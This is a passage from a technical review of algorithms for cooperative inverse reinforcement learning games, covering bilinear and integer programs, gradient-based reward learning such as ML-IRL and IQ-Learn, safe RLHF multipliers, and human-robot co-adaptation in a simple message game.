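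They tested the algorithm on a planning problem for two Mars rovers. The rovers visit six sites and have 15 units of time. At each site, a rover can skip the experiment or perform it, which takes an uncertain amount of time. Some sites are shared, and the team gets an extra reward if both rovers perform the experiment there. With five shared sites, the original program has 180 dimensions. The reduction leaves five, one for each shared site, and converting the program to the form the algorithm requires adds one more.

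With four shared sites, the algorithm solved all 200 test problems optimally in less than a second on average. An earlier exact method had solved 76 per cent of very similar problems, and its longest successful run took about four hours. CPLEX, a commercial solver, solved none of the problems within 30 minutes when they were formulated as mixed-integer programs. With five shared sites, the bilinear algorithm typically found the optimal plan within a few iterations and spent most of its time proving it optimal.

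These results do not carry over directly to CIRL games. The rovers cannot observe or influence each other and interact only through the bonus for shared sites, so six dimensions were enough and the program could use ordinary state-action probabilities instead of histories. A CIRL robot has to respond to what the human does. In a three-step game with three actions per player, it has 243 full-length histories, each of which can contribute a dimension. CIRL games do have the advantage that, once the robot's policy is fixed, the human's best response can be computed separately for each θ, as in the modified Bellman update, so each evaluation of g takes relatively little computation.

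### Turning the product into yes-or-no choices

There is always an optimal pair of deterministic policies, so a planner can restrict every weight to 0 or 1. The product of two such weights is 1 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise, which linear constraints can express.

In the message game, let x(θ, m) be 1 if the human sends m under θ, and let y(m, r) be 1 if the robot answers m with action r. Let z(θ, m, r) represent their product, constrained not to exceed either of them. The objective is half the sum of z over the combinations in which r matches θ. If x and y can be fractions, the program has a misleading solution that sets every x and y to 1/2, sets z to 1/2 for the four successful combinations, and scores 1. This is the averaged measure again. Requiring x and y to be 0 or 1 rules it out and leaves the two real conventions as the optimal solutions.

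Aras and Dutech derive a mixed-integer linear program of this kind for general teams. Only the weights of full-length histories must be whole numbers, because they determine the weights of shorter histories. The program needs only one linking constraint for each history of each player, rather than one for every pair of histories. A solver handles it by branch and bound. It first ignores the restriction to whole numbers, then fixes variables one at a time and discards any branch whose upper bound is below the value of the best solution found so far.

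The table compares their running times with those of GMAA\*, a forward search that builds policies from the first step onwards and discards those that cannot be optimal. Each integer programming entry gives the time of the fastest version that solved the problem.

| Problem for two agents | Steps | Integer program | GMAA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share a channel that carries one message at a time | 5 | 25 s | 5.7 s |
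| Find out by listening which door hides a tiger | 4 | 72 s | 3,208 s |
| Put out fires in a row of houses | 3 | 38 s | 0.4 s |
| Meet on a two-by-two grid | 3 | 1,624 s | 5.8 s |

The integer programs generally did better than dynamic programming but were usually slower than forward search, with the tiger problem as a clear exception. The optimal values reported for the two methods differ on the fire and grid problems, so the versions solved may not have been identical. The timings are more than a decade old, and a modern solver would probably be faster, but the games had only three to five steps and two to five actions per agent.

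Aras and Dutech attribute the poor results on the fire and grid problems to the large number of optimal policies. Branch and bound often found one quickly but then had to examine the others before it could confirm that none was better. CIRL games with free messages also have many optimal policies. With k values of θ and k messages, each of the k! one-to-one assignments of messages to values is a perfect convention. Ten messages give about 3.6 million equally good solutions. A planner can avoid this by fixing one assignment in advance, but only if it detects that the messages are interchangeable.

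### When one side really does minimise

A min-max problem needs a variable to minimise over. Multipliers can fill this role when a planner adds constraints to the objective. The reward parameter θ can also fill it, if the planner wants a guarantee for the worst θ instead of a good average over the prior. In the saddle-point problem of Kamoutsi and colleagues, a single learner maximises, but in a worst-case CIRL game both the human and the robot would. Their policies would still be multiplied together, so the maximisation would be as hard as before.

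The third source of min-max structure is a real conflict of interest. *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) keeps the information structure of CIRL but makes the game zero-sum. An attacker who breaks into a computer network knows θ, which represents the attacker's goal. The defender does not know θ and loses whatever the attacker gains. Both see the state and each other's past actions.

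Suppose the human in the message game now wants the robot to guess wrong. The robot still maximises 1/2 + uv/2, but the human minimises it. The human can exploit any response to the messages by sending the misleading one, and the robot can use any information the messages contain. The only solution is therefore u = v = 0, where the human reveals nothing and the robot ignores the messages. A saddle-point solver that treated the human in a CIRL game as an opponent would return this solution, which gives a cooperative team half the value of the best one.

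However, the zero-sum version is easier to compute. Petrik and Zilberstein note that when a zero-sum game is written as a table of payoffs, their dimension reduction splits the bilinear program into two separate linear programs.

For games with many steps, Zhang and colleagues derive a recursion in which the attacker's value at state s and belief b is

v(s, b) = max over the attacker's rule, min over the defender's, of [immediate reward + γ × expected v(s′, b′)]

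In a POMDP, the value is convex in the belief because information helps the agent who acts on it, whereas the attacker's value is concave in the defender's belief because information helps the opponent. If the defender in the message game believes that θ is 1 with probability b, the attacker can expect min(b, 1 − b), which is highest when the defender is completely unsure.

The defender cannot use this recursion because updating b requires knowing how likely each type of attacker was to take the observed action, and the defender doesn't know the attacker's strategy. A CIRL robot can apply Bayes' rule because the planner chose the human's decision rule together with the robot's. For the defender, Zhang and colleagues construct a second, "dual" game in which a vector with one number per θ replaces the belief. The defender can update this vector using only the attacker's actions and the resulting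 states. Their algorithm, a variant of point-based value iteration, approximates both recursions by solving one linear program for each stored point.

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on randomly generated attack graphs, which show how one security breach makes others possible. The graphs had 6 to 10 nodes, which gave 8 to 64 states and 54 to 676 actions for each player. Attackers earned less against the resulting defence strategies than against strategies from multi-agent IRL, which infers rewards from recorded equilibrium play and then treats them as fixed. Zhang and colleagues attribute the advantage to the attacker being able to hide its aim only for a limited time before it has to act on it. They also state that CIRL's reduction to a problem with one central planner does not extend to their game. Their linear programs do not solve the cooperative game either, because they rely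 on the players having opposed interests.

### Why the robot should not match the human's behaviour

Matching the human's occupancy measure works well for imitation, but it can make a CIRL robot fail even in a very small game.

In the sandwich-and-soup game, the human starts a sandwich with bread and a soup with tomato, and the robot completes either dish by adding bread. The team's success rate is therefore the share of games in which the robot adds bread. If both dishes are equally likely, the human adds bread half of the time and tomato half of the time. A robot that matches these shares succeeds half of the time, whatever rule it uses to choose between them. A robot that always adds bread always succeeds, although its action never matches the human's when the dish is soup.

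The human's recordings also contain no example of the decision the robot has to make, because the human always starts with an empty pot, whereas the robot always finds one ingredient in it. In the office game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot cannot even copy the human's action, because it has different actions to choose from.

Recordings of someone who played the robot's part would be a better target, but they can violate the information constraint. Suppose the data come from many successful pairs in the message game, half of which used one convention and half the other. Pooling the data gives the averaged measure from the first table. Both actions are then equally common after each message, so a robot that fits the data learns to choose at random. The same problem arises if the recorded assistants knew θ from some other source, because their actions then depend on something the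 robot will not see.

### The formulations side by side

No published study appears to compare these formulations on the same CIRL game. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues mention no bilinear or mixed-integer programs for assistance games in their review of earlier work. The sizes in the table come from different problems, so they show what each method has handled but can't be used to rank the methods.

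| Formulation | Kind of problem | What it finds | Value in the message game | Size or main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot may see θ | Linear program | Upper bound on J | 1, with a plan the robot cannot follow | Bound can be loose if the human cannot signal |
| Shared randomness | Linear program | Optimal pair | 1 | One variable per policy pair; about 30 billion for ten values of θ and five actions each |
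| Fixed human | Linear program over histories | Robot's best response | 1/2 + \|u\|/2 | 2,460 histories for four steps and three actions each |
| Bilinear program, Petrik and Zilberstein | Joint maximum, NP-complete | Optimal pair, with an error bound along the way | 1 | Two rovers, six sites, 15 time units |
| Integer program, Aras and Dutech | Mixed-integer linear program | Optimal pair | 1 | Three to five steps on team benchmarks |
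| Matching a demonstrator, Kamoutsi and colleagues | Min-max, linear in each side | Policy that does at least as well as the demonstrator | Undefined, since the human's messages are not robot actions | Needs a demonstrator in the robot's role |
| Opposed interests, Zhang and colleagues | Max-min, one linear program per stored point | Approximate equilibrium of a zero-sum game | 1/2 | Up to 64 states and 676 actions per player |

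## How do gradient methods update the reward estimate and the policy together?

A gradient method stores the robot's estimate of the reward in one list of numbers and its policy in another, and improves both in small steps. It can handle problems far too large for the linear and integer programs of the previous section, such as controlling a simulated body with many joints, but it usually has a weaker guarantee, which is that it converges to a stationary point. Most of these methods treat the human as a fixed demonstrator. A 2026 method lets the robot's behaviour influence the human's, so the data change as the robot learns.

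### The gradient of the likelihood

Maximum-likelihood IRL looks for the reward parameter that makes the demonstrator's recorded actions most probable. Write θ̂ for the robot's current estimate. The method needs a rule that turns θ̂ into action probabilities, and the usual choice is a demonstrator who maximises reward plus entropy. The values of states and actions then satisfy

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

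Q(s, a) = r(s, a; θ̂) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

and the demonstrator takes action a with probability π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). These are "soft" values, because the logarithm of a sum replaces the usual maximum. The robot maximises

L(θ̂) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

where the average is over the demonstrator's behaviour.

Zeng, Hong and Garcia (2024), in *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space*, rewrite L in a form that is easy to differentiate. Since log π equals Q − V, each step contributes r(sₜ, aₜ; θ̂) plus γ times the value of the next state, minus the value of the current one. Over a whole recording the values cancel, except for the first:

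L(θ̂) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ; θ̂) ] − E[ V(s₀) ]

V(s₀) is the most reward plus entropy that any policy can collect from s₀. A small change in θ̂ also changes the best policy, but this has no first-order effect on V(s₀) because the policy was already at a maximum. Only the direct change in the rewards counts, so

∇L(θ̂) = E_demonstrator[ Σₜ γᵗ ∇r ] − E_model[ Σₜ γᵗ ∇r ]

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, like the basis rewards of the saddle-point methods, ∇r is the list of features. The gradient is then the demonstrator's discounted feature counts minus those of the best policy under θ̂. The robot raises the weight of any feature the demonstrator collects more of than the model predicts.

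In the two-room example, suppose a step in B earns θ̂, a step in A earns nothing, and the demonstrator leaves A with probability 0.8 at each step. The demonstrator then spends 8.78 discounted steps in B. At θ̂ = 0, the model predicts a leaving probability of 0.16, which gives 5.97 steps. The gradient is the difference, 2.81, so θ̂ should rise. The gradient reaches zero at θ̂ = 1.76, the same value as in the earlier calculation for this demonstrator.

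### One policy step for each reward step

Computing the exact gradient requires the best policy for the current reward estimate θ̂. Nested schemes, such as the dual ascent used in older IRL algorithms, solve for that policy in full before every update of θ̂. Economists use the same approach to estimate preferences from people's choices. It works well with a few hundred states but is too slow in a large environment.

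Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, removed the inner loop. Each iteration of their algorithm, ML-IRL, does the following:

1. Estimate Q for the current policy and the current θ̂.
2. Replace the policy with one that picks each action with probability proportional to exp Q.
3. Draw one recording from the demonstrator's data and one from the new policy.
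4. Move θ̂ by a step size α times the difference between their feature counts.

The user sets a step size only for the reward update. The policy update is a full step and would converge geometrically to the best policy if the reward estimate were fixed. The policy therefore changes on a faster timescale than the reward estimate. At each iteration, the error in Q shrinks by a factor of γ and grows by an amount proportional to the last change in θ̂, so small reward steps keep the policy close to the best one for the current estimate.

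The table shows the steps of this algorithm in the two rooms, using exact feature counts instead of sampled recordings. The algorithm starts with θ̂ = 0 and a policy that leaves A with probability 0.5, and it uses α = 0.5.

| Step | θ̂ | Chance of leaving A after one policy update | Chance under the best policy for θ̂ | Difference in feature counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 1.91 |
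| 1 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 1.14 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 1.34 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.13 |

At step 1 the reward has just jumped, and the robot still evaluates room A as if it would rarely leave, so it undervalues staying and leaves too often. The difference in feature counts is 0.06, compared with 0.35 for the exact gradient, so θ̂ barely changes. By step 3 the reward changes slowly enough for the policy to keep up. After 20 steps, θ̂ is within 0.1 of the correct value.

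### What the guarantee covers

For a run of K iterations, Zeng and colleagues set the reward step size to α = α₀/K^σ, with σ between 0 and 1. A larger σ keeps the policy closer to the best one but makes the reward estimate change more slowly. At σ = 1/2 the two effects balance, and the bounds on the policy's average error and the average squared gradient both shrink in proportion to 1/√K, so halving either bound takes four times as many iterations.

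A small gradient means that θ̂ is near a stationary point, which may not be the best reward. Zeng and colleagues prove that, for linear rewards, maximum likelihood is the dual of maximum-entropy IRL, an older method that finds the most random policy whose feature counts match the demonstrator's. The weights θ̂ are the multipliers of the matching constraints. This duality makes L concave, so every stationary point is a global maximum, though several values of θ̂ can share that maximum. The 2024 version of the work shows that the solution is unique if the true reward of one reference action is known in every state.

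The 2024 version also bounds the error from having few recordings. With n recordings and rewards between 0 and 1, the estimated likelihood differs from the true one by at most

√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) / (1 − γ)

with probability 1 − δ. At γ = 0.9 and 95 per cent confidence, an error below 0.5 takes about 740 recordings. For a single recording the bound is 13.6, although no policy can earn more than 10 in total. The theory therefore gives no assurance about the experiments, which use a single recording.

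Those experiments used MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which jointed bodies learn to walk or run. On the four-legged "ant", ML-IRL scored 4,984, compared with 1,154 for GAIL, the adversarial method of Ho and Ermon, and 5,926 for the demonstrator. One benefit of recovering the reward is that it can be used to train a different agent. In a second test, Zeng and colleagues learned a reward from one ant and used it to train another with different dynamics. The second ant scored 188 with the reward from ML-IRL and 320 with the true reward. For this test, they used a version of ML-IRL in which the reward depends only on the state, which makes it less sensitive to the dynamics.

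### Reward and policy in a single function

IQ-Learn removes the separate reward estimate. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, start from the observation that a soft Q-function already determines both objects. The policy is proportional to exp Q, and solving the soft Bellman equation for the reward gives

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) as before. For a fixed policy, every reward corresponds to exactly one Q. The min-max problem over policies and rewards therefore turns into a single maximisation over Q:

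maximise E_demonstrator[ φ(r(s, a)) ] − (1 − γ) E[ V(s₀) ]

The term r stands for the expression above, and φ is a concave function that discourages large rewards. If φ(x) = x, the objective is the earlier likelihood L multiplied by 1 − γ. It is concave in Q, so every local maximum is global when the Q-values are stored in a table. This does not hold for a neural network. Continuous actions again require a separate policy, because the sum over actions in V has no simple form.

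Garg and colleagues implemented IQ-Learn by adding fewer than 15 lines of code to standard reinforcement learning software. Trained on a single recording of a simulated humanoid, IQ-Learn scored 5,227, compared with 233 for GAIL and 5,313 for the demonstrator. On a one-legged hopper, the rewards it recovered had a correlation of 0.99 with the true rewards.

A high correlation in the original environment doesn't mean that the reward will work elsewhere. In the two-room example, with a very weak penalty on squared rewards and no requirement that the reward depend only on the room, IQ-Learn selects the reward with the smallest average square among all those that reproduce the demonstrator's 80 per cent: −1.55 for staying in A and 0.04 for everything else. If the two controls are then swapped, a robot with this reward goes to B on only 8 per cent of its steps in A, whereas a robot that had learned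 a reward of 1.76 per step in B would still go on 80 per cent of them.

Garg and colleagues describe this dependence on the environment's dynamics as a limitation and give a variant for rewards that depend only on the state. In the transfer test with the two ants, IQ-Learn's reward produced a score of −1. Approximation adds to the problem. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) attributes the inaccuracy of the implicit reward to a learned Q that does not strictly satisfy the Bellman equation.

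### Work since 2025

Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, show that ML-IRL and IQ-Learn maximise the same likelihood, apart from IQ-Learn's penalty. They also point out that an ordinary gradient step can lower the likelihood if it is too long. Their remedy is to choose the new reward by maximising

(the demonstrator's advantage over the old policy under the new reward) − C × (the largest change in any reward)

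This expression is a lower bound on the new likelihood, up to terms that don't depend on the choice, so the likelihood never falls if the policy step is exact.

However, the constant C is so large that the guarantee is of no practical use. If the largest change in any reward is ε, the first term can rise by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). The penalty is at least 2|A|ε/(1 − γ)², where |A| is the number of actions. This is always larger, so the best choice under the bound is to leave the reward unchanged. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that C is often too large, and their practical algorithm, PIRO, replaces it with a coefficient that adjusts during training. The proof does not cover that version.

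The experiments are more informative than the bound. Three teams have tested IQ-Learn on the same five bodies, with one recorded demonstration for each body, and two of those teams have also tested ML-IRL. The table gives each score as a percentage of the demonstrator's.

| Body | IQ-Learn, Garg and colleagues | IQ-Learn, Zeng and colleagues | IQ-Learn, Chen and colleagues | ML-IRL, Zeng and colleagues | ML-IRL, Chen and colleagues | PIRO, Chen and colleagues |
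|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 100 | 83 | 94 | 87 | 91 | 93 |
| Half-cheetah | 100 | 82 | 31 | 80 | 97 | 103 |
| Walker | 97 | 74 | 55 | 84 | 87 | 102 |
| Ant | 93 | copied | 61 | 84 | 91 | 101 |
| Humanoid | 98 | copied | 34 | 98 | 101 | 108 |

IQ-Learn scores much higher in its inventors' experiments than in anyone else's. Zeng and colleagues found its training unstable and copied two of the original scores when they could not reproduce them. The papers used different recordings and software versions, which may explain part of the variation. ML-IRL's scores are more consistent, but they come only from its inventors and one later team.

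The methods' scores differ more on harder tasks. In the smallest of three mazes for the ant, the demonstrator scored 35.6, PIRO 25.7, ML-IRL 4.2 and IQ-Learn 3.9. On a task where a simulated hand turns a pen, the demonstrator scored 1,063 and PIRO 254, while ML-IRL and IQ-Learn had negative scores. PIRO and ML-IRL take about the same time per iteration, 96 to 178 seconds, while IQ-Learn takes 7 to 57 seconds.

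Other recent work mostly changes the assumptions. *BiCQL-ML* (2025) proves convergence to a unique reward and Q-function, but assumes conditions under which each round of updates brings any two candidate rewards closer together. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does not assume convexity and reaches a stationary point on average. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) drops the alternation. When the policy is proportional to exp Q, the slope of log π with respect to a continuous action equals the slope of Q. The method estimates the slope of log π from the demonstrations, fits Q to it, and then recovers the reward, training each part only once.

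### Learning from recordings of a team

All of these methods imitate one person, but a robot that works beside someone needs to learn a different role. *Dec-AIRL* (Suresh, Gui and Doshi, 2023) uses recordings of pairs of people working together, then puts a robot in the place of one of them. The method is adversarial, like GAIL, but it uses the classifier's output to get a reward for the whole team, and each member's policy may use only what that member can observe. During training, a central value function has access to all the information, but the finished policies don't need it.

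This restriction matters because a robot cannot see everything its partner sees. In one of the two tests, people and robots stood on opposite sides of a conveyor belt and removed blemished onions. A robot that relies on the human's judgement of an onion has to guess that judgement from across the belt. If it guesses that the human will throw the onion away, and the human puts it back, their hands can collide. Suresh and colleagues trained on 40 recordings of four human teams. Over 2,304 states, the Dec-AIRL policy led to 27 such conflicts, compared with 96 and 153 for two methods that assume a fully visible state.

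The physical trial was small, with five sessions of ten onions each, and the human followed a fixed routine. The human and the Dec-AIRL robot removed three of four blemished onions per session on average, compared with three of five for the better of the two other methods and four of four for two people. The other test was a simulated feeding task, in which Dec-AIRL needed 35 steps, compared with 131 and 165 for the other methods and 24.5 for the demonstrator.

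Like a CIRL game, Dec-AIRL has a common reward and private information. But the private information is about the onions, not the human's goal, which is the same in every session. The robot learns the reward before it starts work, and its policy has no memory, so it can't build up a belief about a new person's θ.

### When the robot's behaviour changes the data

*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) motivates its method, BISIRL, with the example of a robot that helps a person through a maze by opening doors the person cannot open. The robot's choice of doors determines which paths the person can take and what the robot can learn from the person's movements. In BISIRL, a learner and an expert act in the same environment, each with its own reward function. The learner can observe its own reward but not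 the expert's.

The method solves a bilevel problem with two sets of parameters, x and y. The parameters y describe the learner's estimate of the expert's reward, and x describe a working version of the learner's own reward. Together, these two rewards define a game whose solution is a pair of policies, one for each player. The learner plays its own policy against the real expert.

At the lower level, the learner holds x fixed, records games with the expert, and chooses y to minimise L(x, y), the negative log-likelihood of the recorded actions plus a small penalty on the size of y. This is the ML-IRL problem again, except that the learner's own policy now affects the recordings. At the upper level, the learner chooses x to minimise f(x, y), the negative of the true reward it would earn under the pair of policies. It can evaluate f because it observes its own reward.

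A change in x affects f directly and also through the best y for that x, y\*(x). At y\*(x) the slope of L in y is zero. It has to stay zero when x changes, which gives

dy\*/dx = −(∂²L/∂y²)⁻¹ × ∂²L/∂y∂x

The chain rule then gives the full derivative of the upper objective, the hypergradient:

∂f/∂x − (∂²L/∂x∂y) (∂²L/∂y²)⁻¹ ∂f/∂y

The second term corrects for how the estimate of the expert's reward will respond. Computing this term exactly takes time proportional to H², where H is the length of a game.

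Mao and colleagues approximate the derivatives by random perturbation. They shift all the parameters at once in a random direction, then in the opposite direction, and divide the difference in the function's value by the change in each parameter between the two points. For a function with slopes 3 and 1, shifting both parameters up gives the estimate (4, 4), and shifting the first up and the second down gives (2, −2). Each estimate is poor, but their average is (3, 1). This method reduces the time to order H. It also needs only two perturbed policy pairs per estimate, whereas changing one parameter at a time would need two for each parameter. Every pair requires a run of multi-agent reinforcement learning.

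After K rounds, the average squared hypergradient is at most of order 1/√K. The algorithm doesn't have to solve the lower level fully in each round. The required number of inner steps grows with the fourth root of the round number and is two at round 50. As with ML-IRL, the result is a stationary point. The proof also relies on L being strongly convex in y. Mao and colleagues assume that the negative log-likelihood is convex, which Zeng and colleagues could prove only for linear rewards.

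The algorithm also falls short of its motivation because the hypergradient formulas hold the current recordings fixed when differentiating L. The learner collects new recordings after each change in x, so its behaviour affects the data, but the gradient omits this effect. So the gradient would give the robot in the maze no incentive to open a door to find out where the person wants to go.

### Four experiments, none with people

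Mao and colleagues tested BISIRL on four simulated problems. In a deception game, two agents try to reach a landmark without revealing to an adversary which landmark is their target. In the strategy game StarCraft, two allied units fight a stronger enemy, and one of them knows the reward. In a street crossing, a robot and a pedestrian walk to different destinations without colliding. In a computer network, a defender blocks an attacker. The table gives the learner's reward. The reference method is given both rewards from the start, the cooperative method assumes they are identical, and ML-IRL ignores the learner's influence on the expert.

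| Problem | Reference | BISIRL | Cooperative method | ML-IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 5.03 | 4.84 | 7.59 | 13.09 |
| StarCraft | 19.01 | 18.87 | 18.94 | 17.56 |
| Street crossing | −20.22 | −21.09 | −54.20 | −101.45 |
| Computer network | −16.96 | −17.38 | −21.68 | −20.13 |

BISIRL comes within about 5 per cent of the reference on all four. Mao and colleagues call the reference the best achievable performance, but it is not an upper limit, since the cooperative method gave both sides more reward than the reference did in the deception game. When interests conflict, an equilibrium need not maximise anyone's reward, and a learner can score highly because the method has misjudged its opponent. Closeness to the reference therefore shows how well BISIRL found the right behaviour for both sides, and it did well on that measure.

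Modelling the interaction helps most clearly in the street crossing, where the pedestrian and the robot have to respond to each other. There, methods that misrepresent the pedestrian's aims lose two to five times as much reward as BISIRL. In StarCraft, where the two rewards are identical, the cooperative method does as well as BISIRL.

### Why BISIRL does not solve a CIRL game

In BISIRL, as in a CIRL game, a robot learns a person's reward while acting alongside that person, but the BISIRL robot also sees its own reward. The two rewards are the same in a CIRL game, so a robot that saw its own would also see the human's and would have no hidden goal to infer. It would still have to learn how its partner behaves, as the second unit in StarCraft does, but ordinary reinforcement learning on the observed rewards would be enough.

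If the reward is hidden, as the 2016 definition requires, the upper level can no longer evaluate f. It could use the lower level's estimate of the human's reward instead, but if that estimate is wrong, the upper level optimises for the wrong goal and the value of f won't show the error. A single estimate also leaves out the robot's uncertainty, which can lead the robot to make the wrong batch in the office game.

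The human's side also differs, because BISIRL's expert pursues its own reward and does not choose actions to inform the learner. An optimal CIRL pair may depend on such choices. BISIRL could still be useful for a robot whose interests only partly overlap with a person's, like the one at the crossing, or as a starting point for a cooperative method that replaces the observed reward with a belief.

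### A multiplier that enforces safety

Primal-dual gradient methods also appear in work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Liu, Kline and Wei (2026), in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study a system that should be as helpful as possible while staying sufficiently harmless. If V_r is its expected helpfulness and V_g its expected harmlessness, the problem is to maximise V_r subject to V_g ≥ b. The corresponding objective is

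V_r + λ (V_g − b)

Gradient steps adjust the policy to increase the objective and adjust the multiplier λ, which cannot be negative, to decrease it. As a result, λ rises when the system is more harmful than the constraint allows and falls when it is less harmful.

In a one-step example, suppose one answer has helpfulness 1 and harmlessness 0.2, and another has helpfulness 0.4 and harmlessness 0.9. With b = 0.55, the best policy gives each answer half of the time. The multiplier settles at the value that makes the two answers equally good, where 1 + 0.2λ = 0.4 + 0.9λ, or λ ≈ 0.86. One unit of harmlessness is then worth about 0.86 units of helpfulness. In the saddle-point methods for a fixed demonstrator, by contrast, the multipliers of the matching constraints were the reward.

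Liu and colleagues compare an action with the policy's usual choice without fitting a reward function. They show M people two recordings, one that starts with the action and one that follows the policy. If a known curve relates the difference in value to the probability that a person prefers the first recording, the share who prefer it can be used to estimate the difference. With the usual logistic curve, a share of 73 per cent corresponds to a difference of about 1. They also ask people whether a recording is harmless and use the answers to update λ.

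After T iterations with recordings of length H, the average shortfall in helpfulness and the violation of the constraint are both at most of order

1/√T + √(log M / M) + γᴴ/(1 − γ)

The terms in the bound come from optimisation, the limited number of judges and cutting the recordings short. The bound applies to the distance to the global optimum, not just to a stationary point. The algorithm's main drawback is the human effort it requires, because it needs comparisons for every state and action. The simulated test, with 10 states, 4 actions and 64 judges, requires 2,560 judgements of helpfulness and 2,560 of harmlessness per iteration for each set of recordings.

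A second algorithm avoids this by comparing the current policy with a randomly perturbed one, much as BISIRL estimates its derivatives. Its optimisation error shrinks only as T^(−1/4). In the test, it converged far more slowly than the first algorithm, and having few judges hurt its performance more. Both algorithms have so far run only with simulated judges.

The global guarantee is possible because the method optimises only one policy. People judge behaviour but do not act in the environment, so the problem does not involve the product of two unknown policies that causes a duality gap in the message game.

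## What happens when the human and the robot keep adapting to each other?

When the human and the robot both learn, each one's best policy depends on what the other has learned. Their shared reward usually rises, but it can level off at an equilibrium where it is far lower than under the optimal pair of policies. Which equilibrium they reach depends on how they start, how they break ties and whether one of them commits to a policy first.

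### Alternating best responses

In the simplest procedure, the human and the robot take turns switching to a best response to the other's current policy. The shared reward J never falls, because each player could always keep its old policy. If the players switch only when J strictly rises, and the game has finitely many deterministic policies, the procedure must stop at an equilibrium.

That equilibrium can be excellent or poor even in the message game, where the value is J = 1/2 + uv/2. Here u again measures how strongly the human's messages depend on θ, and v measures how strongly the robot's actions depend on the messages. If the human starts at u = 0.1, the robot's best response is v = 1. The human then moves to u = 1, and the team always succeeds. If the human starts at u = 0, every robot policy earns 1/2. If the robot breaks this tie by ignoring the messages (v = 0), the human has no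 reason to start signalling, so the process stops with the value at 1/2.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) proves that when players share their payoffs, an optimal pair is always an equilibrium, but other equilibria can be arbitrarily worse. *Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization* (2026) gives an example where two players each choose a number. The best choice is (0, 0), but if the first player starts at 4, alternating best responses stop at (4, −4). In the class of games that paper studies, alternating best responses reach the best equilibrium if the players' collective benefit is differentiable. This doesn't hold for all games, since J is also differentiable in the message game, where the procedure can fail to reach the best equilibrium.

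The procedure also assumes that the human finds a best response. The blog post *the value alignment problem as an interactive game* defends this assumption when the robot's policy is fixed, because the human then faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem and has time to solve it. A commenter replied that this assumption hides most of the difficulty, and that cooperation would be fairly easy if robots could already infer goals from behaviour.

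A robot that works with real people has to predict their response, because it can't compute it for them. *Learning Human Preferences for Physical Human-Robot Cooperation* (van der Spaa, 2024) describes a method for a robot arm that carries an object with a person. After each attempt, the robot updates its estimate of the person's reward function, correcting for its own influence on what the person did. It then predicts the person's next response and computes a new policy for itself. With novice users, this robot took fewer wrong actions than one that imitated its partner. The argument that J never falls does not apply to this method, because the person and the robot have separate reward functions.

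### Small steps in the message game

Gradient learners move a little at a time instead of jumping to a best response. In the message game, the human sends a with probability p₁ when θ is 1 and p₂ when θ is 2, so u = p₁ − p₂. Raising p₁ increases J at the rate v/2, and raising p₂ decreases it at the same rate. A gradient step of size η therefore adds ηv to u. By the same reasoning, it adds ηu to v. Adding and subtracting the two updates gives

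u + v ← (1 + η)(u + v)

u − v ← (1 − η)(u − v)

until a probability reaches 0 or 1. The sum grows and the difference shrinks, so the players come to agree on a convention, and the sign of u + v at the start decides which one. The table shows two runs with η = 0.5. Each player's two probabilities start at equal distances from 1/2.

| Step | u | v | J | u | v | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.30 | 0.43 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.38 |
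| 1 | 0.35 | −0.05 | 0.49 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.13 | −0.13 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.06 | −0.06 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.03 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.50 |

In the run on the left, the human leans towards one convention and the robot leans less strongly towards the other. The robot adopts the human's convention, and the team ends with a perfect code. In the run on the right, they lean equally strongly towards opposite conventions. Both move away from their own convention at the same rate and end at the stationary point u = v = 0, which has value 1/2.

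A small change in the starting point can prevent this failure. If v starts at −0.49 instead of −0.50, the sum u + v is 0.01 and grows by half at every step, so the team reaches a perfect code after 14 steps. A random start almost never lies exactly on the line u = −v, and a little noise pushes the players off it.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* gives an example in which half of all random starts lead to one convention and half to the other. Every training run finds an optimal pair and achieves a return of 1, but a human and a robot from separate runs can still be mismatched.

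### A charge of 0.2 for speaking up

A small cost turns the fragile failure into a stable one. Suppose that message b costs the team 0.2 each time the human sends it. The value becomes

J = 1/2 + uv/2 − 0.2 × (1 − (p₁ + p₂)/2)

where the last bracket is the probability of message b. With a perfect code, the human sends b half of the time, so the best pair is worth 0.9.

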